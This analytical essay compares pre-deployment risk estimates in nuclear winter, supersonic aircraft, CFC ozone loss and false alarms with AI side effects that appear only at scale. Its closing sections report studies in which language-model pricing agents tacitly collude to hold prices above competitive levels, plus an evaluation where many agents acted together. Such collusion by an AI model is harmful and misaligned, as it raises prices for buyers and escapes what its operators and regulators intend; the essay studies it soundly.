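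Even the reduced cooling that his associates proposed would have been disastrous. A third of a 40°C drop is about 13°C, and Sagan cited advice that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn. Livermore also had an internal study from 1983, since released by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. According to Portside (2024), which reprinted the group's account, the study found that a full-scale war could reduce the light reaching the ground in the northern hemisphere by 90% or more and cool continental land by up to 30°C. Sagan gave the same upper figure after allowing for winds.

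Other critics attacked the scientists' conduct. Russell Seitz complained in 1986 that *Science* had printed the TTAPS paper while 136 pages of supporting data were still listed as "in preparation". The complaint was fair because readers could not check the result without the data. That same year Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, criticized nuclear winter research for a "lack of scientific integrity". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post hostile to the theory, quotes him and a similar verdict from George Rathjens, also of MIT. Rathjens had long supported arms control, and Sagan had thanked him for his comments on the *Foreign Affairs* article, so support for nuclear weapons can't explain his view.

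Martin found that the critics mostly objected to method and had not built climate models themselves. Their objections gave reasons to distrust the TTAPS figure but did not provide a better one. He also thought that the first papers leaned towards the worst case. For example, the companion paper on biological effects raised the possibility of human extinction in its summary and conclusion, but did not discuss it in the text or consider a place like Tasmania, a southern-hemisphere island with hydroelectric power and many sheep.

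### What governments did with the theory

In 1984 Congress ordered the Defense Department to review the science of nuclear winter and explain its implications for weapons policy, arms control and civil defence. The department's reply, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), accepted that smoke from a large war could cool the northern hemisphere, but stated that the size of the effect could not be predicted "even in gross terms".

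The scientific part was fairly even-handed. It said that unrecognised processes might make the effect more or less serious, and it mentioned both the rain that would remove smoke and the sunlight that would lift it. Its most striking figures came from a study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, which found that wildfires would produce over 30 times less smoke in July than TTAPS assumed, and almost 300 times less in January. These figures did not apply to smoke from burning cities, which mattered more.

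The policy part left American policy unchanged. Weinberger recalled that after each earlier discovery of a global effect, officials had concluded that the basis of American policy would be sound even if the effect were very severe. He argued that the country still needed a strong deterrent and that missile defence offered a way to reduce the threat. Officials who already put preventing nuclear war above almost everything else can reasonably say that the prospect of a worse war only strengthens their view. But this doesn't answer Congress's narrower questions, such as whether to aim at cities, which depend on the size of the effect. A few months later, a consulting firm told the Pentagon that moving people from cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.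 The Pentagon had not released the study, and the newspaper obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

The Defense Department declined to estimate the risk and kept its existing policy, so this was not a politicized revision. Many others also found that the theory supported what they already believed. Sagan wanted far fewer weapons, while President Reagan used nuclear winter to justify missile defence. Reason argued for more modern weapons, aimed away from cities, and for more fallout shelters.

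The Soviet government announced that scientists had adequately proved nuclear winter. Leon Goure, a political scientist, told Congress in 1984 that the only lesson Soviet sources drew was that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He also said he saw no public sign that nuclear winter had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence. The Defense Department, quoted by Scouras and colleagues, complained that the Soviets repeated American analysis back to the Americans and used it for propaganda. A more careful American intelligence study, The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), drew partly on a scientist who had defected and concluded that Soviet leaders' private views were unknown.

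The claim of proof went well beyond the evidence, but the propaganda did not make the Soviet calculations wrong. MacCracken, who worked at an American weapons laboratory, got similar results with a climate model like Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's, as Robock and colleagues recall in their 2023 history.

Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowledge of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. Robock and colleagues believe their field helped end the arms race. Scouras and colleagues call such claims particularly speculative and find no definitive evidence that the theory changed US or Soviet policy. Gorbachev's statement is some evidence that it did, but a retired leader has reason to remember his decisions as guided by science and conscience.

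### Why the research stopped

By 1994 scientists had almost stopped publishing significant work on nuclear winter, though nobody had disproved the central claim. Scouras and colleagues suggest four reasons: the end of the Cold War made a large war seem unlikely, nobody could agree on what to do about the risk, the scientific uncertainties were still large, and the politics gave officials an excuse to ignore the subject.

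They attribute the decline in publications mainly to the end of the Cold War, but their own count suggests that it began for another reason. Output peaked soon after 1983 and had fallen to one or two publications a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Other causes, such as a lack of new computing power or fatigue with the dispute, could explain the early drop.

Political motives are hard to detect when people lose interest in a risk, because nobody has to announce or defend the loss of interest. It can still have the same effect as lowering the estimate. After 1991, officials could plan as though the risk of nuclear winter were small without anyone having calculated that it was.

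Funding sources also changed when research revived. American government agencies had paid for most of the work in the 1980s. According to the 2023 history by Robock and colleagues, the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security did not fund their later work, and the two civilian agencies that usually supported them would not consider proposals on the subject. The Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation, began funding research in 2017. Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and a Swiss government task force on disarmament had each funded a study before then. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency paid for the studies at Los Alamos and Livermore. So by 2020, most of the money came from bodies with a known position on nuclear weapons.

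### The laboratories and the disarmament scientists

Ross argues that the weapons laboratories' interests have shaped their position in the dispute. If smoke from an enemy's burning cities would starve the attacker, even a successful first strike is suicidal, and the weapons that make it possible are worth less. By this argument, a laboratory whose budget depends on those weapons has a reason to doubt that the smoke would have this effect. Ross also complains that laboratory scientists have far more resources than university scientists but do not work with them. In 2023, while answering a technical question from the National Academies committee, the Los Alamos climate scientist Manvendra Dubey turned to national security and urged scientists to be "very even handed". Ross replies that preferring moderate estimates whatever the observations show is itself a bias.

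In their 2026 article, Robock and colleagues criticize the Pentagon and the federal science agencies but do not blame the weapons laboratories, which they want to join universities and United Nations agencies in common studies. They also report an argument from nuclear strategists that might explain official reluctance. If the United States dwells on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, its enemies may conclude that it would not use its weapons.

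The laboratories also have a strong case. Before 2018, a small group with many authors in common had produced most of the work on regional nuclear war, and other teams often borrowed its figure of 5 Tg of soot. The group's members say openly that they want to abolish nuclear weapons, and Scouras and colleagues point out that several papers in the field end by calling for abolition. Nobody had simulated the fires in this war all the way from the burning streets to their effect on the climate. The weapons laboratories had the computer codes to do so and knew more than anyone about nuclear explosions. When one group supplies both a warning and its key assumption, outsiders should check that assumption, and sceptics are likely to check it most thoroughly.

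Both camps do better on the three questions than their opponents admit. Los Alamos based its low estimate on a new simulation of the fire and published its methods. The simulation turned all the carbon in the burned fuel into soot, which raised the estimate, but it also used little fuel and left out condensing moisture, which lowered it. Robock's group based the longer winter it reported in 2007 on new simulations of soot rising as sunlight heats it. In 2019 Toon, a TTAPS author in the disarmament camp, accepted that real wildfire smoke pointed to a somewhat shorter winter.

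Ross groups Livermore with Los Alamos among the institutions that dispute severe effects. Livermore's 2020 study doesn't fit that account, because it found that burning cities with plenty of fuel would cool the climate. This was the second time, after 1983, that a laboratory with strong reasons to find a small effect found that it could be large.

### How much a motive tells us

A source's motive to favor one answer is a reason to give its reports less weight, and we can calculate how much less. Suppose we think a certain war is equally likely to have a large or a small effect on the climate. An unbiased laboratory gets the answer right 90% of the time, so its report of a small effect raises the chance that the effect is small to 90%. A biased laboratory also reports a small effect 90% of the time when the effect is small, but it does so 60% of the time when the effect is large. Its report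 raises the chance only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

The biased laboratory reports a large effect 40% of the time when the effect is large and 10% of the time when it is small. If it does report one, the chance that the effect is large rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Livermore's findings therefore deserve more attention than another low estimate from Los Alamos or another high one from a disarmament campaigner.

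None of these figures measures how much wood there is in Lahore. Once a group publishes its fuel loads, computer code and assumptions, other people can check them directly instead of guessing how far to trust the group. Motive matters most when the evidence stays private, as it often does in AI companies.

### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for before releasing an AI model. The first version, published in December 2023, tracked four categories, including persuasion (the ability to change what people believe or do). It barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated "high" in any category after safeguards. OpenAI rated several models, including GPT-4o, "medium" for persuasion.

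In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said it would instead address the problem through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. The new framework would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

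OpenAI's argument is reasonable. A laboratory test of one model reveals little about whether a campaign could swing an election, whereas investigators can observe real influence operations and shut them down. The company had also given some warning of the change. In February 2025 it kept the model behind its "deep research" tool out of its interface for software developers while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion.

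It also announced the change and gave its reasons, but these concerned criteria and enforcement and included no measurement showing that the danger had shrunk. The criterion about speed will also tend to exclude slow harms, however large they become. Opinions usually shift gradually, over many conversations with many people, so mass persuasion is likely to be a slow harm that depends on scale. With the category gone, no persuasion rating can block a release, so the company will never have to revise such a rating.

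The same update allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The company promised to announce any such change publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause shows that competition influenced the framework, but not that it was why OpenAI dropped persuasion.

### Research inside the companies

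In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, one of the company's economists, had left in September, and according to WIRED his parting message described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company's economists did rigorous work on both the benefits and the disruptions of AI.

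Kwon's answer is about which subjects the company should discuss, but the allegation is that unwelcome findings were harder to publish. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what OpenAI held back. Suppose a team completes ten studies, five favourable to AI and five unfavourable, and the company publishes all the favourable ones but only one of the others. Five of the six studies that readers see will be favourable, even if every published study is sound.

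In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind made two statements that are hard to reconcile about whether AI is speeding up AI research. A speed-up would give everyone less time to notice a problem with one generation of models before the next arrives. In October, the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the technology site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in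 the laboratory's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If research problems get harder, so that the same effort yields 20% less progress each year, and AI lets researchers do 25% more, the two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). AI would then be a major factor in progress even though progress was not speeding up. This explanation works less well for Argon. If Kavukcuoglu was including that model among the recent gains, he credited AI with gains that the October report attributed to computing power and investment.

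Either statement could have a motive, since regulators may be reassured to hear that progress is not speeding up, and investors and recruits may like to hear that AI is improving itself. An estimate of how much AI assistance contributed to each rise in the index would be more useful than speculation about motives, as would knowing whether that estimate changed between October and the end of November.

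## Supersonic aircraft, CFCs and the record of false alarms

People remember nuclear winter partly because it is so striking, but some other cases went differently. Chemists warned that supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer before any airline had a large fleet of them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, had been in use for about four decades before anyone gave a similar warning. Governments have also sometimes acted on warnings about dangers that turned out not to exist.

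### The airliner fleet that nobody built

In the late 1960s the US government was funding two prototypes of a supersonic airliner and expected manufacturers to build 500 to 800 of them. The aircraft would cruise at about 20 kilometres, in the stratosphere, where exhaust can linger for years. The first worry was that water vapour in the exhaust would reduce ozone. *Pollution of the stratosphere* describes a study of this effect for 500 aircraft, and in a December 1970 paper Harrison estimated the ozone loss at about 3%.

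Nitrogen oxides looked far more dangerous. They destroy ozone in a cycle:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂
NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second reaction regenerates the nitric oxide (NO) used up in the first, so one NO molecule can destroy many ozone molecules. Crutzen had proposed in 1970 that this cycle helps set the natural amount of ozone, but nobody mentioned his proposal when a government advisory board gathered experts in Boulder, Colorado, in March 1971. *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991) reports that the meeting voted down by a wide margin a motion that "the effect of nitrogen oxides on ozone may not be neglected".

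Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, then made his own estimate. He assumed that the nitrogen oxides stayed up for two years and spread evenly around the globe. Nobody could yet calculate how winds would spread the exhaust, so he varied how far it spread above and below the flight path from 1 kilometre to 16. The ozone loss came out between 3 and 23%. He settled on 13%, give or take 10, with losses of up to 50% near the busiest routes. The range made a better argument than a single precise figure would have, because even the mildest assumption gave a loss large enough to matter.

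A later estimate of the natural supply of nitrogen oxide to the stratosphere supports Johnston's concern. At the emission rate he assumed, the supersonic fleet would have added about as much each year as nature does.

Congress stopped funding the airliner in 1971, but ozone was a late addition to a debate about economics, national priorities and sonic booms. The case is therefore good evidence that people can find an effect of scale before deployment, but it gives little reason to think that finding one will stop the deployment.

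### A prediction that changed sign and changed back

That autumn Congress assigned the Department of Transportation to find out who was right. Its Climatic Impact Assessment Program (CIAP) held four general conferences, prepared six monographs and issued its findings in January 1975. It paid for laboratory measurements of reaction rates and for some of the first measurements of nitrogen compounds in the stratosphere. It also studied how ozone loss would affect living things and the economy.

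Researchers at MIT simulated the fleet for the programme and found an average ozone loss of 12% worldwide and 25% in the worst-hit region. Time's *Pre-Mortem on the SST* (1974) reported that the evidence justified the fears of 1971. CIAP recommended redesigning the engines to emit one-sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide.

Scientists at Livermore kept recalculating the effect of a standard fleet as knowledge of the chemistry improved. From 1978 to 1980, they found that the aircraft would *increase* ozone.

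This was possible because nitrogen oxides also make ozone. Low in the atmosphere they react with methane to form it, much as they do in city smog, but higher up they destroy it. CIAP's researchers had put the crossover between the two effects at about 13 kilometres, well below the cruising height. New laboratory values for reactions involving hydrogen compounds seemed to move it above 20 kilometres, so the exhaust would have made ozone. Chemists then remeasured the reactions by more direct methods, and the estimated crossover fell back to between 12 and 14 kilometres. By 1988 the calculated ozone loss was about the same as in 1974.

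A government that consulted the best available calculation in 1979 would have concluded that the aircraft were good for the ozone layer. The calculation was made in good faith, but it depended on a few reaction rates that later turned out to be wrong.

The return to the old figure doesn't prove that CIAP was right in 1974, since two calculations can agree by accident. Prather and Watson, who introduced Johnston's review, called the CIAP assessment inconclusive in view of later advances. By then manufacturers were proposing new supersonic aircraft, and the simulations were still very sensitive to their inputs. In one of them, lowering the flights from 18–21 kilometres to 15–18 cut the ozone loss from 7.6% to 0.7%. Replacing the assumption about how the air mixes with another that was equally plausible beforehand then cut the loss to 0.01%. Johnston said that no simulation could yet support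 a decision about which heights between 14 and 19 kilometres were safe.

In a later report, *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still expected supersonic aircraft in the stratosphere to reduce ozone. Experience hasn't settled the matter, because the 13 Concordes in service around 1990 were too few to have a global effect.

### How work on aircraft led to CFCs

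CFCs came into use around 1930 and seemed unusually safe because they don't burn, are not very toxic and hardly react with anything. Testing a single refrigerator would not have revealed a problem with them.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this lack of reactivity was the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle like the one for nitric oxide. *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), a report by the US government's Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, called Molina and Rowland's paper the first scientific report to express this concern.

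According to Johnston and colleagues, researchers in the aircraft programme, CIAP, discovered in 1973 that chlorine destroys ozone in this way, which gave Molina and Rowland some of the concepts they used. Crutzen likewise came to study the smoke from nuclear war through his work on ozone. Both discoveries depended on people who were studying a related problem and already understood the part of the atmosphere that the technology would affect.

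The three discoveries are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because they came from one small field within about 12 years and Crutzen contributed to two of them. They still suggest that a developer who tests only its own product is unlikely to find such effects, since no amount of work on refrigerators would have revealed the chemistry of the stratosphere.

### Four estimates of ozone loss

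Rowland and Molina first warned that CFCs could eventually destroy 20 to 30% of the ozone layer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986). The National Academy of Sciences then assessed the danger four times in eight years. Its 1976 report supported the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978 anyway.

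| Year of Academy report | Estimated eventual ozone loss | Change from the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | |
| 1979 | 16.5% | Up by a factor of 2.2 |
| 1982 | Roughly 8% | Down by a factor of 2 |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Down by a factor of about 2.7 |

The first two figures come from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). The third follows from the headline of *Ozone Depletion* (Science News, 1982), which said the estimates had halved. The last is the range the Los Angeles Times described as widely accepted by 1984.

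The estimates were not converging, even though the last three, taken alone, suggested that the danger was fading. If scientists had been closing in on the right answer, the corrections should have tended to shrink, but the last was the largest. Around the time of the second estimate, a British government report had warned that understanding was too limited for such figures to mean much. That doubt applied equally to the high estimate of 1979 and the low one of 1984.

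### The hole that no estimate included

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their Halley station was falling sharply every spring. In October 1983 it had dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time, about a third less than the normal level of about 300. One Dobson unit is the amount of ozone that would form a pure layer 0.01 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. The accepted calculations predicted a global loss of about 1% per decade.

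The calculations had covered only reactions between gases and left out those on the surface of cloud particles. In the gas reactions, most chlorine soon ends up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't attack ozone. But in the Antarctic winter the stratosphere gets cold enough for clouds to form, and these two compounds react with each other on the cloud particles. This releases chlorine in an active form and locks nitrogen into the particles as nitric acid. With fewer nitrogen oxides in the air, less of the chlorine can return to its harmless form. When sunlight comes back in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone very quickly.

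In 1986, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on cloud particles explained the Antarctic ozone hole, and an airborne expedition confirmed this the following year. Johnston's history of CIAP lists chemistry on particles among the subjects the programme had considered by 1975. Scientists had the general idea about ten years before anyone worked out where it mattered, as they had with the smoke from burning cities.

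The Academy was also estimating a quantity that would have hidden the hole. Antarctica covers about 2.7% of the Earth's surface. If a third of the ozone above it disappears for two months of the year, the global annual average falls by

1/3 × 0.027 × 2/12 ≈ 0.15%

An estimate of 2 to 4% could therefore have been right about the average while missing a huge local loss. An average is a reasonable summary when a loss is spread evenly, but nobody had shown that the loss would be.

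### What happened to the satellite data

British scientists had been measuring Antarctic ozone since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, spring ozone at two British stations had been falling since the mid-1970s. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented unusually low readings from Syowa station at a conference in 1984, but few people took notice.

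NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked on the satellite data, reject the popular story that NASA's software discarded the low values as errors and that nobody at the agency knew about the hole until the British paper appeared.

By their account, the software compared each measurement with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, the lowest with 200 Dobson units of ozone. It flagged values far outside the range as unreliable but did not delete them. Processing ran about nine months late, so the team didn't see the readings for October 1983 until June 1984. Within hours they noticed that many values had been flagged. They first suspected a failing instrument, ruled that out, and then compared their figures with the published record from the American station at the South Pole, which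 showed a normal level of about 300 units.

The South Pole readings were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, and the station later retracted them. The Halley readings would have settled the question, but the British had not sent them to the international archive. NASA's team waited for the next spring's data from the South Pole, which matched the satellite's. In December 1984 the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but the British published first.

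An earlier chance to check the low values at Halley came in October 1983, when Shanklin wrote to NASA asking whether satellites could confirm them. His letter went to a centre in Virginia that launched balloons and rockets, but the satellite group worked in Maryland, and there is no record that anyone passed it on.

Farman gave a less kind account in an oral history interview, which a reader quoted in a comment below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). He said that NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking at it. The conference summary is good evidence that someone was, since it was submitted five months before the British paper came out. Schmidt blames poor communication between isolated groups more than overconfidence in software. He also thinks that the satellite team, the South Pole group or the Japanese would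 soon have found the hole if Farman had not.

The predictions had also affected the monitoring. When the satellite's instruments began to degrade, an expert panel correctly judged them unsuitable for detecting the small changes that simulations predicted. But a loss of one-third is much easier to detect than a loss of 1%. The stations at Halley and Syowa avoided this problem because they kept measuring the same patch of sky regardless of what changes were predicted.

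### Starfish Prime

A single use of a technology can have unexpected side effects. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in an artificial radiation belt, which damaged several satellites over the following months. The harm depended on what else was in orbit. The same explosion in 1956 would have damaged no satellites, because there were none, so a successful test then would not have revealed the risk six years later.

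### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

All these cases involve a danger that was real or at least plausible. A fair test must also include warnings that proved false, which the best-known collection of cases originally left out. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs, where the warning came well before effective action. Its editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. The agency also acknowledged that most of the report's authors had taken part in the events they described. Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on CFCs.

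To fill the gap, a second volume included *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the suspected risk did not exist.

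| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The science is still undecided | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No government ever regulated it | 11 |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the 28 real risks was the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed. The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of American maize and the 1976 swine flu.

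The swine flu case is the most instructive, because the response itself had a side effect that could be detected only at scale. After an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and the epidemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million of everyone else. That implies 200 to 400 cases among 40 million people, rather than the usual fewer than 40. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 300,000 volunteers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at a rate of one in 100,000.

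Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced, but their evidence is too weak to support this. The share of false alarms depends heavily on what counts. It is 4 out of 88, or 4.5%, across all cases, but 4 out of 32, or 12.5%, if the undecided cases are left out. They also count an alarm as false only if it led to regulation. That makes sense for judging governments, but it excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which was certainly a false alarm in the ordinary sense. If all 11 alarms that didn't lead to regulation were unfounded, including them would raise the share to 15 out of 43, or 35%.

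Some of their verdicts are also generous to the people who raised the alarm. One reason they give for rejecting the claim that Americans overreacted to the danger of nuclear power is that reactors were expensive, which has no bearing on whether the fear of radiation was justified. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

The more basic objection is to how the cases were found. Most of the 88 came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation who had reason to make their lists long. The fact that so few examples held up weakens those critics' case, but it doesn't show how often precautionary regulation turns out to be unnecessary, because the cases were not a random sample of such regulations. The number that held up also can't be compared with the number of missed warnings in the European Environment Agency's two volumes, since the editors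 chose those warnings because they were missed.

A better study would take every precautionary rule that one agency made in, say, the 1980s, and check 20 years later which of the dangers were real. To count missed warnings, it would also have to follow up the warnings the agency did not act on. Even that would leave out harms that nobody warned about, as was the case with CFCs for their first four decades.

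## AI effects that testing a single AI model does not show

Scientists could measure the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer once they knew where to look. AI models affect markets, laboratories and governments, where people change their behaviour in response. Researchers have field data on a few of the possible side effects, only simulations of others, and only arguments about the most serious ones.

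### Petrol prices in Germany

The best field data are older than today's language models. In 2017, AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations. It takes in costs, sales and competitors' prices, and keeps adjusting a station's price to increase its profit. German stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, so the software can track competitors' prices closely and researchers have a record of them. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record to study margins, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost.

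No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team, describes the four measures they used: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, how it reacted to oil price shocks, and how it reacted to local weather shocks. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

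Stations that adopted the software might also have had better managers, who would raise margins with or without it. To account for this, the team predicted whether each station had adopted it from how many other stations of the same brand had, since head offices probably helped to pay for the software. Using these predictions, the team estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

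Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing from adopting the pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none did. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported that margins at pairs of competing stations stayed the same if one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, if both did, starting about a year later. When both adopted, the stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which makes undercutting pointless.

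Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning that firms keep prices high without agreeing to. Clark and Ershov note that simply adopting such software would not break competition law in most countries, because a violation depends on communication between firms.

A trial at one station would have found no harm to drivers, and a trial at many stations might have missed it too. Suppose that every town has two stations and that each adopts independently. The share of towns where both have the software is then the square of the adoption rate:

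| Stations with the software | Towns where both have it | Average rise in margins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 31% |

At 10% adoption, nobody could pick out the effect from ordinary changes in fuel prices.

The team inferred adoption from pricing habits, which is the study's main weakness, because a station that changed its habits for some other reason would count as an adopter. The average effect also rose from 9% in the draft to 15% after the team revised its list of habits. The result for competing stations barely changed, however. Isolated stations gained nothing, which is a useful check, because they should have gained too if the software had merely got better at predicting demand. It is unknown whether rival stations bought the same product, which could have passed information between them, or different ones.

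### Language models as price-setters

Older pricing software needed a long period of trial and error. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), a language model can set prices from written instructions on its first day, and several airlines, including Delta, have adopted generative AI for pricing.

Fish and colleagues simulated a market with two firms and gave each firm an agent, which is a language model with a goal and the means to act on it. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents saw all past prices but could not communicate. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. This also happened with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the first experiments.

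Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Agents set higher prices when the instructions repeated that long-run profit was the goal than when they included a reminder that a lower price sells more. To find out why, the researchers returned to an earlier point in some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so its written reasoning at least partly determined its pricing.

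*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers, where each unit costs 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller earns 0.08 per round, and if all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20. But if one seller drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and they earn 0.08 each. High prices should therefore collapse unless the other sellers respond to undercutting.

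Lee tested 11 combinations of four cheap AI models as sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. Four copies of a Claude model captured 79% of it, four copies of a Gemini model 72%, and four copies of a DeepSeek model 24%. Four copies of a GPT model captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers left.

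On average, markets that mixed AI models from different companies were about as collusive as markets with only one model, so mixing did not reliably help buyers. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model results, and markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Even a test with four copies of one AI model would therefore be a poor guide to what happens when that model operates alongside others.

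Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more optimistic. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead the agents planned, how much they knew about rivals' prices, and how many of them there were:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data | 7% |
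| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Real firms differ in all these ways, so Keppo and colleagues expect collusion to be fragile in practice. Lee's results make that less certain because four copies of Claude or Gemini kept most of the monopoly profit, though four sellers were enough to weaken collusion among DeepSeek-R1 agents. The two studies used different AI models and measures, and neither shows that any particular number of competitors is safe.

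The way a firm connects an AI model to its market can also affect prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated two sellers of identical goods. The cheaper seller gets every customer, and theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and chose one price each round could keep prices high against agents of the same kind. Agents that saw a summary and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the AI model and its instructions would miss part of what determines the price.

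All this evidence about language models comes from simulated markets, where demand follows a formula and no new competitor can enter. The German data make a similar effect in real markets more plausible, but nobody has measured it there yet.

### From a few agents to many

Keppo and colleagues' results also show that extrapolating from a small group is risky. Going from two sellers to three raised prices, but with five sellers the effect almost vanished. A researcher who stopped at three might have predicted still higher prices with five.

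Thousands of AI agents may soon work in the same market or computer network, but few researchers have studied groups that large. In at least one incident outside simulated markets, many of the agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted together, according to an August 2026 report by METR, an independent evaluator.

Theory suggests that failures could spread abruptly through such a group. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), two US Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, argue that the spread of failures between interdependent agents has a threshold. In a simple version, each failing agent causes R others to fail on average. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If R is above 1, failures can keep spreading until few vulnerable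 agents are left.

A test of one agent measures how often the first failure happens, but not R, which depends on how users connect the agents to each other. Users could raise R above 1 by adding connections, without changing the AI model.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes scenarios of this kind of interaction. In one, agents that trade electricity all react alike and make the market unstable. In another, agents in a welfare system end up giving people something like a social score, although nobody designed one. These scenarios help researchers decide what to look for, but they do not show how likely such events are. Darius and colleagues describe research on the subject as only beginning.

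### Many agents failing at once

Agents can also fail together without affecting one another. In a correlated failure, many units fail at the same time because they share a cause, such as the same underlying AI model.

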